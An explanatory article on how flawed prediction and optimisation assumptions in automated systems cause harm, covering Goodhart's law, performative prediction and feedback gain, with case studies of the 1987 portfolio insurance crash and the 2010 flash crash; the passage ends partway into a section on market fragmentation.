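# Risks of building theories of prediction and optimisation into AI systems in markets and infrastructure

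## How a theory of prediction or optimisation gets built into an automated system

Automated decision systems are computer programs that forecast some quantity and act on the forecast, often without anyone checking each action. Firms and governments use them to trade shares, set prices, order stock, balance electricity grids and decide who receives a benefit. Every such system is built on a theory of how the world behaves and what is worth maximising, even if its builders never wrote one down. If the theory is wrong, the system repeats the mistake in every decision, perhaps thousands of times before anyone checks.

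The problem is older than machine learning, which means fitting a model to data by computer instead of writing its rules by hand. Several of the best-known failures, including the automated selling in the stock market crash of October 1987, involved fixed rules and no machine learning. By 2026, researchers were running simulated markets of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as placing orders rather than only giving advice. The underlying assumptions have changed much less than the technology over that period, and the example of a bank that automates its lending shows where they come in.

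### From data to action

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of such a bank, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the example in more detail.

The bank must first choose what to predict. It wants to know whether a loan will turn out well over its whole life, but nobody can look that up. Its records do contain defaults, so it predicts default as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), also relies on a proxy. The bank assumes at this step that the proxy tracks its real aim.

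Next the bank fits a model to its past borrowers, which assumes that the future resembles the past. This assumption fails under *distribution shift*, when the world changes so that the model's training data no longer describe it. In a recession, for example, borrowers would default more often than the model predicts. The data are also unrepresentative from the start if they include only offers that people accepted.

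The system then uses the forecasts to calculate an *objective*, the quantity that its builders want it to make as large or as small as possible. Here it might be expected profit, which is interest income minus expected losses. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare writing down an objective to writing a contract, which never covers every eventuality. They conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

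The bank then charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, assuming that its own actions don't change the risk it has just measured. But a higher rate is harder to pay, and some applicants will change their payment patterns once they learn what the model rewards.

The bank also assumes that if it misjudges a group of borrowers, other lenders will not misjudge the same group in the same way at the same time. This assumption is easy to miss because it concerns other people's systems. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that many systems make at the same time and in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh argue that a market can tolerate faulty AI shoppers only if each buyer is too small to move prices much, and the buyers' mistakes average zero and are independent of each other. If either condition fails, prices can stop reflecting what people want. The argument is theoretical, but it illustrates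 the general point that averaging over many systems removes error only to the extent that the errors differ.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is more likely to fail under optimisation than under prediction. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and Goodhart (2006) repeats the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes back to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularised. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of parents who buy more books because a model uses the number of books in the house to predict school success.

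Goodhart's law can take effect without anyone gaming the measure. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and the regressional kind needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. Height and basketball skill are imperfectly correlated, so a team chosen purely for height will be less skilled than its height suggests. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the correlation held. This is harder to anticipate because behaviour within that range gives little warning.

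How bad does it get? One way to make the question exact is to write

proxy = goal + discrepancy

and ask what happens to the goal, on average, among cases where the proxy is extremely high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign case. Suppose that goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, are independent, and the goal varies with three times the variance of the discrepancy. Then about three quarters of every extra unit of proxy is real progress. The correlation between proxy and goal still fades to nothing among the very top cases, so the bank could no longer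 rank its best applicants against each other, but they would be good applicants.

The answer changes when the discrepancy has heavy tails, meaning that it takes extreme values far more often than it would under a bell curve. If the goal has no such tails, an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error. If the discrepancy is also independent of the goal, raising the proxy eventually brings no improvement in the goal. If large discrepancies instead tend to accompany low values of the goal, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises.

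Goodhart's law is not a law in the strict sense, because whether it applies, and how severely, depends on the shape of an error that the builder usually can't observe. Majka and El-Mhamdi concede that in practice "we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy".

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The assumption that the system's own actions change nothing fails when it makes a *performative prediction*, which is a prediction that changes the outcome it is about. Performative prediction overlaps with Goodhart's law, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it doesn't require manipulation. For example, if drivers leaving a concert all follow the app's fastest route, they will clog that route even though no one is trying to fool the app.

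Return to the bank, with invented numbers. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers default when the bank adds no surcharge for risk, and that each percentage point of forecast risk leads to a surcharge that raises actual defaults by half a point. In percentages,

defaults = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

The first model learns from records that predate the surcharge and forecasts a default rate of 10 per cent. The bank prices its loans on that forecast, and 15 per cent of borrowers default. The bank's analysts take this for ordinary distribution shift and retrain the model on the new data. The new forecast is 15 per cent, so the surcharge goes up and 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 20 per cent, the level at which it matches the default rate it produces. The data then show no forecasting error, even though the bank's pricing causes half of the defaults.

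Replace 0.5 with 1.2 and retraining never settles.

| Model | Forecast when the factor is 0.5 | Forecast when the factor is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| Fifth | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Sixth | 19.7 | 99.3 |

The forecasts in the right-hand column keep rising until the seventh would have to exceed 100 per cent. They stop there only because the bank has no borrowers left who repay.

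Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. β and γ describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. β is an upper limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining settles on a single stable model if the world reacts weakly enough to the model, relative to how clearly the loss favours one best fit. With squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, which is why retraining settles when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2.

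With limited data, the guarantee for full retraining holds only if ε is below half of that limit. The condition also assumes that outcomes respond smoothly to the model, but real lenders often use a cut-off, so a tiny change in the score can flip a decision. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of such a jump, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

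### A stable forecast can still be a bad one

Even when retraining settles on a stable forecast, that forecast may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at 62.5 per cent, where the forecast matches the actual rate of heads. Yet average squared error is lowest at a forecast of about 66.7 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3 per cent of the time. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting existing patterns,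 from steering, which reduces it by making outcomes more predictable.

The gap between the stable model and the best one is small in the coin's case, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that it can be arbitrarily large. In one of the paper's examples, the condition for convergence is met and retraining converges on the model with the largest error.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be valid, because people would react to them. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that some forecast will come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the continuity requirement and proved that a forecaster can efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts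 if outcomes stay within fixed bounds and the forecaster may randomise. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, 20 per cent of the events given a 20 per cent chance happen.

Perdomo also shows that calibration may be of little use, so this may not be a complete answer to Morgenstern. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is calibrated to within any tolerance. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this set-up. Forecasting zero every time would have made the event happen 1 per cent of the time, with an error of 0.01.

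"Bad" here means uninformative, but a model can also harm people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so patients who have them are less likely to be treated. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner, yet the model ranks patients by survival at least as well as before, so anyone monitoring that ranking would report a success.

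A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome it forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend money on helping them. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the forecast turns out wrong, as the districts intended. High accuracy after deployment can therefore accompany harm or benefit, and falling accuracy may mean that the help is working.

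### Feedback gain

The factor of 0.5 in the bank's equation has a name in its own right. The *feedback gain*, written g, is the share of a disturbance that an automated response sends back in the next round. Suppose a recession adds one percentage point to defaults. After retraining, the surcharge adds another half point, then a quarter, then an eighth. In general,

total effect = first effect × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …)

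and for g between 0 and 1 the sum comes to

total effect = first effect / (1 − g).

When g is 0.5, the one point becomes two. The same formula gives the 20 per cent at which the bank's forecasts settled (10 divided by 0.5), and the formula for the coin's stable point has the same form.

Engineers should worry about gains near 1. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the first effect by 10, 0.95 by 20, and 0.99 by 100. If an engineer measures g as 0.9 when it is really 0.95, the estimate misses half of the total effect. The formula no longer applies when g is 1 or more. For example, entering 1.2 gives the bank a default rate of minus 50 per cent, which satisfies the equation, but retraining moves the rate away from that value.

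Correlated errors can make a group of systems unstable even when each is stable on its own. For example, four banks might lend to the same borrowers and use the same model, each with a gain of 0.3. If one bank tested its system while the others did not respond, it would find that a disturbance dies out quickly. But when all four respond to the same disturbance in the same direction, their gains add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so the disturbance grows.

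### What speed adds

In the formula, the effect depends on the number of rounds, not on how long each round takes. With a gain of 0.5, about 97 per cent of the total effect has arrived after five rounds. If a bank retrains its model once a year, somebody has most of five years to ask why defaults keep rising. A system that measures and acts every second reaches the same point in five seconds.

When the gain is below 1, speed mostly shortens the time people have to notice a disturbance, but above 1 it determines how large the disturbance grows before anyone can intervene. At a gain of 1.2, a disturbance doubles roughly every four rounds. If a round takes one second and a person needs a minute to read an alarm and reach the controls, the disturbance would in theory grow more than 50,000-fold over those sixty rounds. No market or power grid can absorb that much growth, so the money, stock or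 capacity runs out first unless an automatic safeguard acts sooner.

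## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 per cent. Both figures come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady Commission. Much of the selling came from *portfolio insurance*, a strategy under which pension funds and other large investors sold as prices fell. A computer calculated the size of each trade from a fixed formula, with no machine learning. The formula did not account for the trade's own effect on the market.

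### An option made out of trades

A put option is the right to sell a share at a set price, the strike, on a set date. Someone who owns a share and a put with a strike of 100 will have at least 100 on that date, however far the share has fallen. But puts were expensive, and McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes* says there was too little trading in index puts in 1987 to protect large portfolios.

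In 1976 Hayne Leland, an economist at Berkeley, had the idea of replicating a put option with a mix of shares and cash instead of buying one, as MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity*. The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton had shown that such a mix, continuously adjusted, would pay exactly what an option pays. Leland and his colleague Mark Rubinstein developed the strategy, and their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, marketed it, according to *Investments*, a set of lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis.

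For a share protected by a put, and with interest at zero, the Black-Scholes formula gives

shares to hold per share insured = N(d1)

d1 = (ln(S/K) + ½σ²T) / (σ√T)

S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years and σ the volatility, which measures how widely the price swings over a year. N(d1) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below d1. With a strike of 100, volatility of 20 per cent and one year to run, d1 is 0.1 at a price of 100, and the investor holds about 0.54 of a share for each share insured. If the price drops to 90, d1 falls to about −0.43 and the holding to 0.33, so the investor has to sell about a fifth of a share.

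| Share price | Shares held | Value of shares | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.72 | 79.0 | 35.3 | 114.3 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 108.0 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 30.1 | 73.5 | 103.6 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 12.4 | 88.8 | 101.2 |

The investor starts with 108 to secure a floor of 100. If the market rises, the final payout is about 7 per cent less than what 108 would have grown to without insurance. This is the only cost if the formula's assumptions hold.

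### What the formula left out

The formula assumes continuous trading. As the price falls from 100 to 80, the investor sells a little at 99, a little more at 98 and so on, and ends up with 101.2. If the price instead drops straight to 80 before anyone can trade, the investor still holds 0.54 of a share, now worth 43.2, and 54 in cash. The total is about 97, below the floor the strategy was supposed to guarantee. No insurer traded continuously, and many adjusted their positions about once a day.

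The model also assumes steady volatility. At 20 per cent a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3 per cent. On 19 October the price of futures on the S&P 500, a broader share index, fell 29 per cent. MacKenzie and Bamford cite a calculation by Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein that, under the model, such a fall had a probability of 10 to the power of −160. No market has existed long enough to test a probability that small, but the fall shows that the model was wrong about large falls.

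Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, defined true portfolio insurance as a position with zero probability of loss. After the crash, Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, conceded that it had undermined the low transaction costs and continuous prices that every programme depended on. He also reported that most programmes had still delivered the promised minimum, although many did worse than expected.

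The assumption that mattered most to everyone else was that the insurers' trades had no *price impact*, which is the change in price that an order itself causes. This amounts to setting the feedback gain at zero. The Task Force's figures give a rough idea of how large the gain could have been. It put insured assets at $60 billion to $90 billion and found that a typical model called for sales of more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. At the lower figure, each 1 per cent fall calls for about $1.2 billion of sales. Suppose that selling this much lowers prices by half a per cent (an invented number). Then g is 0.5, and if bad news takes 5 per cent off share prices, the total fall approaches

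5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10 per cent.

With $90 billion insured and the same price impact, the gain g is 0.75 and the same news causes a fall of 20 per cent. Insured assets more than quadrupled during 1987, so the gain must have risen steeply unless the market's capacity to absorb selling grew as fast. A client would not have seen this change by checking its own programme.

### From Wednesday to Monday

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October with news that the US trade deficit for August was about $1.5 billion larger than expected and that members of Congress were filing a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers. Portfolio insurers responded mainly by selling index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. They sold the equivalent of $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion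 on Friday.

The market had dropped about 10 per cent by Friday's close. The Task Force estimated that the portfolio insurers' models therefore called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

On Monday, portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures. People usually quote this as more than 40 per cent of futures volume, excluding trades by market makers (dealers who buy and sell throughout the day). It was about 21 per cent of all futures trading. Together with the $1.7 billion of shares that insurers sold on the New York Stock Exchange, these sales made up about 14 per cent of the $41 billion traded in the two markets.

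The selling spread from futures to shares through *index arbitrage*, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. When portfolio insurers pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. After about 2 p.m., delays in the exchange's order system made this trade unreliable, and many arbitrageurs withdrew. Without their buying in the futures market, the gap between the two prices widened until it deterred buyers of shares as well.

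Prices also fell because other traders anticipated the insurers' sales. They could work out roughly what the models required, so they sold first and hoped to buy back more cheaply. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the futures trader at Leland's firm warned his bosses that making every sale the strategy required would send prices to zero. The insurers made only a small fraction of the required sales.

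The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". *Liquidity* is how much can be bought or sold at once without moving the price much. On an ordinary day an insurer could sell futures easily, and it planned as though it could still do so when every other insurer was selling. Pension funds had also held more shares during the boom because they expected to be able to sell them quickly. The official dealers on the New York exchange, who were supposed to keep trading orderly, began Monday with no more than $3 billion of buying power, and the insurers alone sold nearly twice that across the two markets.

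### Did portfolio insurance cause the crash?

According to the Task Force, the news started the decline and price-insensitive selling turned it into a crash. Portfolio insurers did much of that selling, but so did a few mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back. *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash* (Baigent and Massaro, 2005) goes further and calls portfolio insurance the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of the events.

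The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC 1988), which regulates US futures markets, argued that a downward spiral between portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs could explain at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices. In its view, a general change in what investors thought shares were worth led to the realignment, rather than the reverse.

The strongest evidence against the Task Force comes from abroad. Richard Roll pointed out in *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989) that the crash was worldwide and strikingly similar across countries. According to figures from Roll's work reproduced by McGraw Hill, the market fell 22.1 per cent in Britain and 21.6 per cent in the United States, though only 7.7 per cent in Japan. Explanations specific to one country, such as American pension funds following a formula, do not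 easily account for London falling as far as New York.

Contagion from New York could account for much of the similarity between the falls in different countries. Tokyo lost only 2.5 per cent on Monday, before New York opened, and just under 15 per cent the following night, which suggests it was reacting to New York. London is harder to explain, because it was already down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before US trading began. But a storm had kept London closed on Friday, so it had Friday's fall in New York to catch up with, and some American mutual funds were selling there to get ahead of the rush at home. None of this is evidence that portfolio insurance, rather than ordinary fear, started the contagion.

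The Chicago futures exchange suspended trading at 12.15 p.m. on Tuesday, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This was close to an experiment, and the results fit the Task Force's account well, although the suspension also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares. The Task Force later recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause trading on a market when prices move beyond a set limit.

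Only about 3 per cent of US shares changed hands between 14 and 19 October, but share values fell by about $1 trillion. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, accept that traditional models can't explain how so little selling could cause such a large fall. In their model, investors try to infer from the price what better-informed people know. When portfolio insurers sell, the price falls, and investors who don't know why take the fall for bad news. They lower their own estimates of what shares are worth, so they don't buy at the lower price as they otherwise would. The same sale lowers the price far less if everyone knows that the sellers are following a formula.

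According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article critical of the strategy, Gennotte and Leland found that insured assets equal to 5 per cent of the market could set off a 30 per cent decline if nobody recognised the insurers' selling. The insured share in 1987 was smaller, roughly 2 to 3 per cent on the Task Force's figures, and many traders knew roughly what the insurers were doing. The result therefore shows that such a crash is possible but doesn't establish that the 1987 crash happened this way. Leland had helped to found the firm that sold portfolio insurance, but the model hardly exonerates the product, since it implies that even a little hedging can be dangerous. The financial economist Merton Miller suggested that insurers might have attracted buyers sooner by announcing their sales in advance.

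Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, explain the size of the crash without assuming mistaken beliefs. They measure time by the pace of trading instead of by the clock, and compare the selling in five crashes, including 1987, with the large orders that institutions routinely place. Measured this way, the selling imbalances that had seemed small were extreme outliers, big enough to have caused crashes.

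The Dow closed at 1,738 on Monday and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 over the following days, recovering between a third and a half of Monday's loss. If feedback caused the recovered part of the loss and a lasting change of opinion caused the rest, the feedback gain was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This estimate is crude because the Federal Reserve had promised to supply money to the financial system and companies had announced more than $6 billion of share buybacks, which would have raised prices anyway. Still, a real decline that feedback substantially amplified fits the evidence better than either extreme.

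### Option prices before and after the crash

The crash also changed the market the theory was meant to describe. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options (rights to buy) traded at 30 to 40 per cent above the model's prices. Traders sold the options that were overpriced according to the model, and market prices soon moved towards the model's prices.

MacKenzie and Bamford think that traders' use of the model may have helped it pass a stricter test. Running the formula backwards gives the volatility implied by an option's price. If the model is right, all options on the same share imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options that broke this rule, so that they could buy the cheaper option and sell the more expensive one. Such trading narrows the differences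 in implied volatility. When Rubinstein tested the model against real prices, it broadly passed.

That success ended abruptly in 1987. Since then, implied volatilities have varied with the strike price, and protection against large falls typically costs more than the formula's price. MacKenzie (2006) says option theory became "less true" after the crash. He and Bamford call this *counterperformativity*, meaning that using a model makes the world less like it. It is a self-defeating version of performative prediction.

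Both halves of the claim call for some caution. The exchange opened the same year Black and Scholes published their model, and competition among professional traders would probably have lowered option prices without any theory. The second half depends on portfolio insurance having made the crash worse, which MacKenzie treats only as a possibility. The lasting change in option prices is much better established than its cause.

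### Leveraged funds in 2026

The same feedback can now arise without portfolio insurance in its 1987 form. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent volatility in South Korean share prices as evidence that leveraged exchange-traded funds can amplify falls. An exchange-traded fund has shares that trade on an exchange, and a leveraged fund promises a multiple of an index's daily return. It does this by following a fixed rule, again without machine learning.

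Take a twofold fund with 100 of capital, which holds 200 of shares or equivalent contracts. A 10 per cent fall costs it 20, leaving capital of 80 and holdings of 180. Twice 80 is 160, so the fund must sell 20. In general,

sale = capital × L × (L − 1) × fall,

where L is the multiple. A threefold fund with the same capital would have to sell 60. The twofold fund's sale is a fifth of its capital after a 10 per cent fall, almost exactly what the typical insurance model called for in 1987.

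Funds that bet against the index add to this selling. With L = −1, the formula again gives a sale of 20, because a fund that gains from the fall has to enlarge its bet. Anyone who knows a fund's capital and its multiple can calculate the size of its trade in advance. That should make its selling harder to mistake for bad news, but it also makes it easier to sell ahead of the fund, as traders did with portfolio insurers in 1987. The Bank doesn't estimate how much the Korean funds added to the falls, and it judges that the effects on other markets were limited.

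## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 4 per cent in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the US futures and share-trading regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the crash to one automated program that was selling index futures. Like the portfolio insurers' formulas in 1987, the program followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. It adjusted its pace to how much everyone else had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

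### From 2.32 to 3.08 p.m.

Economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers were already struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The E-mini is an S&P 500 future that trades only on one electronic exchange in Chicago. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, with no price limit or timetable. Such programs were ordinary. Investors picked one from a menu and could cap its share of trading volume, as the CFTC's chairman explained to the Senate that month (Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*).

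The first buyers included long-term investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. As in 1987, the arbitrageurs spread the selling to the share market, by selling individual shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the S&P 500. The high-frequency traders did not intend to keep what they bought, and soon began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. The CFTC and SEC found that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

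By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. One second later, at 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At that moment a circuit breaker paused futures trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to interrupt any chain of stop orders that was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

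Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month show the S&P 500 down 1.78 per cent on the day at 2 p.m., 4.35 per cent at 2.40 p.m. and 8.58 per cent at its low between 2.45 and 2.47 p.m. About half of the fall to that low happened before the steepest few minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Sell orders, including small investors' stop orders, reached markets where few people were still offering to buy. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, but an investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss. By 3.08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

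### Volume as a sign of liquidity

A volume target is based on the theory that the market can absorb more selling when many contracts are changing hands. On most days volume is a reasonable proxy for liquidity, because a busy market usually has more buyers. However, volume also includes resales. When one high-frequency trader sells a contract to another, volume rises by one, but the market can't absorb any more selling than before.

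The program couldn't distinguish resales from new demand, because the exchange doesn't publish traders' identities. It does publish the size of the waiting orders at the ten nearest price levels on each side, which is a more direct measure of liquidity than volume. Those orders were disappearing while volume rose sharply. A program that tracked them, or that had a price limit, would have slowed down.

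Instead, its own selling could speed it up. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute, counting the program's own sale. Write s for the number it sells per minute and V for the volume that would have occurred anyway. Once the pace settles,

s = 0.09 × (V + k × s)

s = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09k).

With a feedback gain of 0.09k, the program sells 1 / (1 − 0.09k) times as fast as it would if its own sales had no effect on volume. Because the program used volume from the previous minute, about thirteen rounds of feedback could occur during the fall from 2.32 to 2.45 p.m.

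| k | Feedback gain | Selling rate after 13 rounds | Selling rate once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.5 times | 10 times |
| 12 | 1.08 | 21.5 times | never settles |

The values of k are invented for illustration, and a constant k is itself a simplification. The example still shows why nobody would have noticed the problem in ordinary use. With k at 5, the program sells less than twice as fast as intended, but with k at 10, it sells ten times as fast as intended. The value of k depends on what other firms' computers do with the contracts, which the fund neither chose nor observed.

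The selling on 6 May was far faster than normal. Over the previous three days, about 99 E-mini contracts had traded per second. At 9 per cent of that volume, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but it took about 20 minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same fund had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, because it had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account. Some of the extra speed on 6 May came from the European news, which had made the whole day busy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

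### What the account records show

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on who did what. It uses records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded in that period. The paper identifies intermediaries, which are accounts that buy and sell all day but hold little. An intermediary's net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5 per cent of what it had traded, and its holdings had to stay close to that position from minute to minute. The paper labels the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. It uses only the three earlier days to choose both groups, so an account that changed its behaviour during the crash would still be in its group.

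High Frequency Traders accounted for 29 per cent of volume on 6 May, well over a million contracts, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000. Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group had a duty to keep buying, unlike the official dealers on the New York exchange in 1987. The program alone was selling 75,000 contracts, so the two groups could not have absorbed them however fast they traded. Most of the excess went to traders who moved in and out of larger positions and were probably selling shares at the same time.

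Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether either group had changed its behaviour. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the current and recent changes in price. On the three ordinary days, Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell, as traditional dealers do, while High Frequency Traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed significantly, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern barely changed while prices were falling.

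Even so, behaviour that is harmless on a normal day may cause harm when few buyers are left. Shortly before the five-second pause, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell substantially further. That is about twenty seconds' trading in a normal market, but it was nearly twice what all the waiting buyers had offered to take at the low.

The study also shows that these firms got ahead of slower traders by taking sellers' offers just before prices rose. On the ordinary days, they did 34 per cent of the buying that accepted a seller's posted price. Their share was 58 per cent in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and fell to 15 per cent just after it. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

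Kirilenko and colleagues softened their conclusion about High Frequency Traders over time. In their 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version, they wrote that the traders had "contributed to it by demanding immediacy", which means insisting on trading ahead of others. They made neither claim in the published article, where they noted that prices and holdings influence each other, so comparing them can't establish which caused which. The evidence therefore gives no sign that High Frequency Traders started the crash, and leaves open how much they added to it.

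The number of traders can also rise, rather than fall, when prices jump. *When Prices Dislocate* (Menkveld, 2025) describes a study by Menkveld, Lucas Saru and Shihao Yu of sudden price moves in EuroSTOXX 50 futures, which track the shares of large companies in the euro area. They combined order data with confidential records of who traded, and found that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose during such moves. However, the additional buyers may not have been willing to buy much, and most of these moves were very different from the 2010 crash.

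### The exchange's objection

The exchange objected, with some reason, that the fund had been only a small part of the market. The fund's program was designed to stay at 9 per cent of volume, and its 75,000 contracts made up less than 1.6 per cent of the day's trading. It also sold more than half of them after the low, while prices were rising.

But the objection compares the fund's selling with total volume, as the program did, and most of that volume came from traders moving in and out of positions. A better comparison is with the buying by investors who meant to keep their contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that during the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the program sold in those minutes. Without the program's selling, the two sides might have been close to balance, assuming that everyone else had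 behaved the same. Kyle and Obizhaeva likewise compare the sale with large orders by other single sellers, such as Société Générale's in January 2008, when the bank was quietly selling a rogue trader's index futures.

When trading resumed after the five-second pause, prices rose even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. Perhaps the pause gave other firms' computers time to send new orders, and the auction then brought those buyers together. If so, the crash depended on the temporary absence of buyers as much as on the size of the sale. The exchange argued roughly this, but its argument doesn't explain why the buyers had left.

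CME Group, which owns the exchange, also argued that its futures market had held up better than the market for SPY. It calculated that, at the height of the incident, the E-mini's price range within each minute was as little as a fifth of SPY's. But it used the period from 2.45 to 2.50 p.m. in New York, which was almost entirely after the pause, when the futures were already recovering. The figures are little guide to how the futures market held up in the minutes before, when orders to buy futures had almost run out.

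### Broken links between markets

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) focuses on arbitrageurs. While arbitrage works, it connects a large seller in one market to buyers in all of them. If it stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market, so a sale of the same size moves the price much further.

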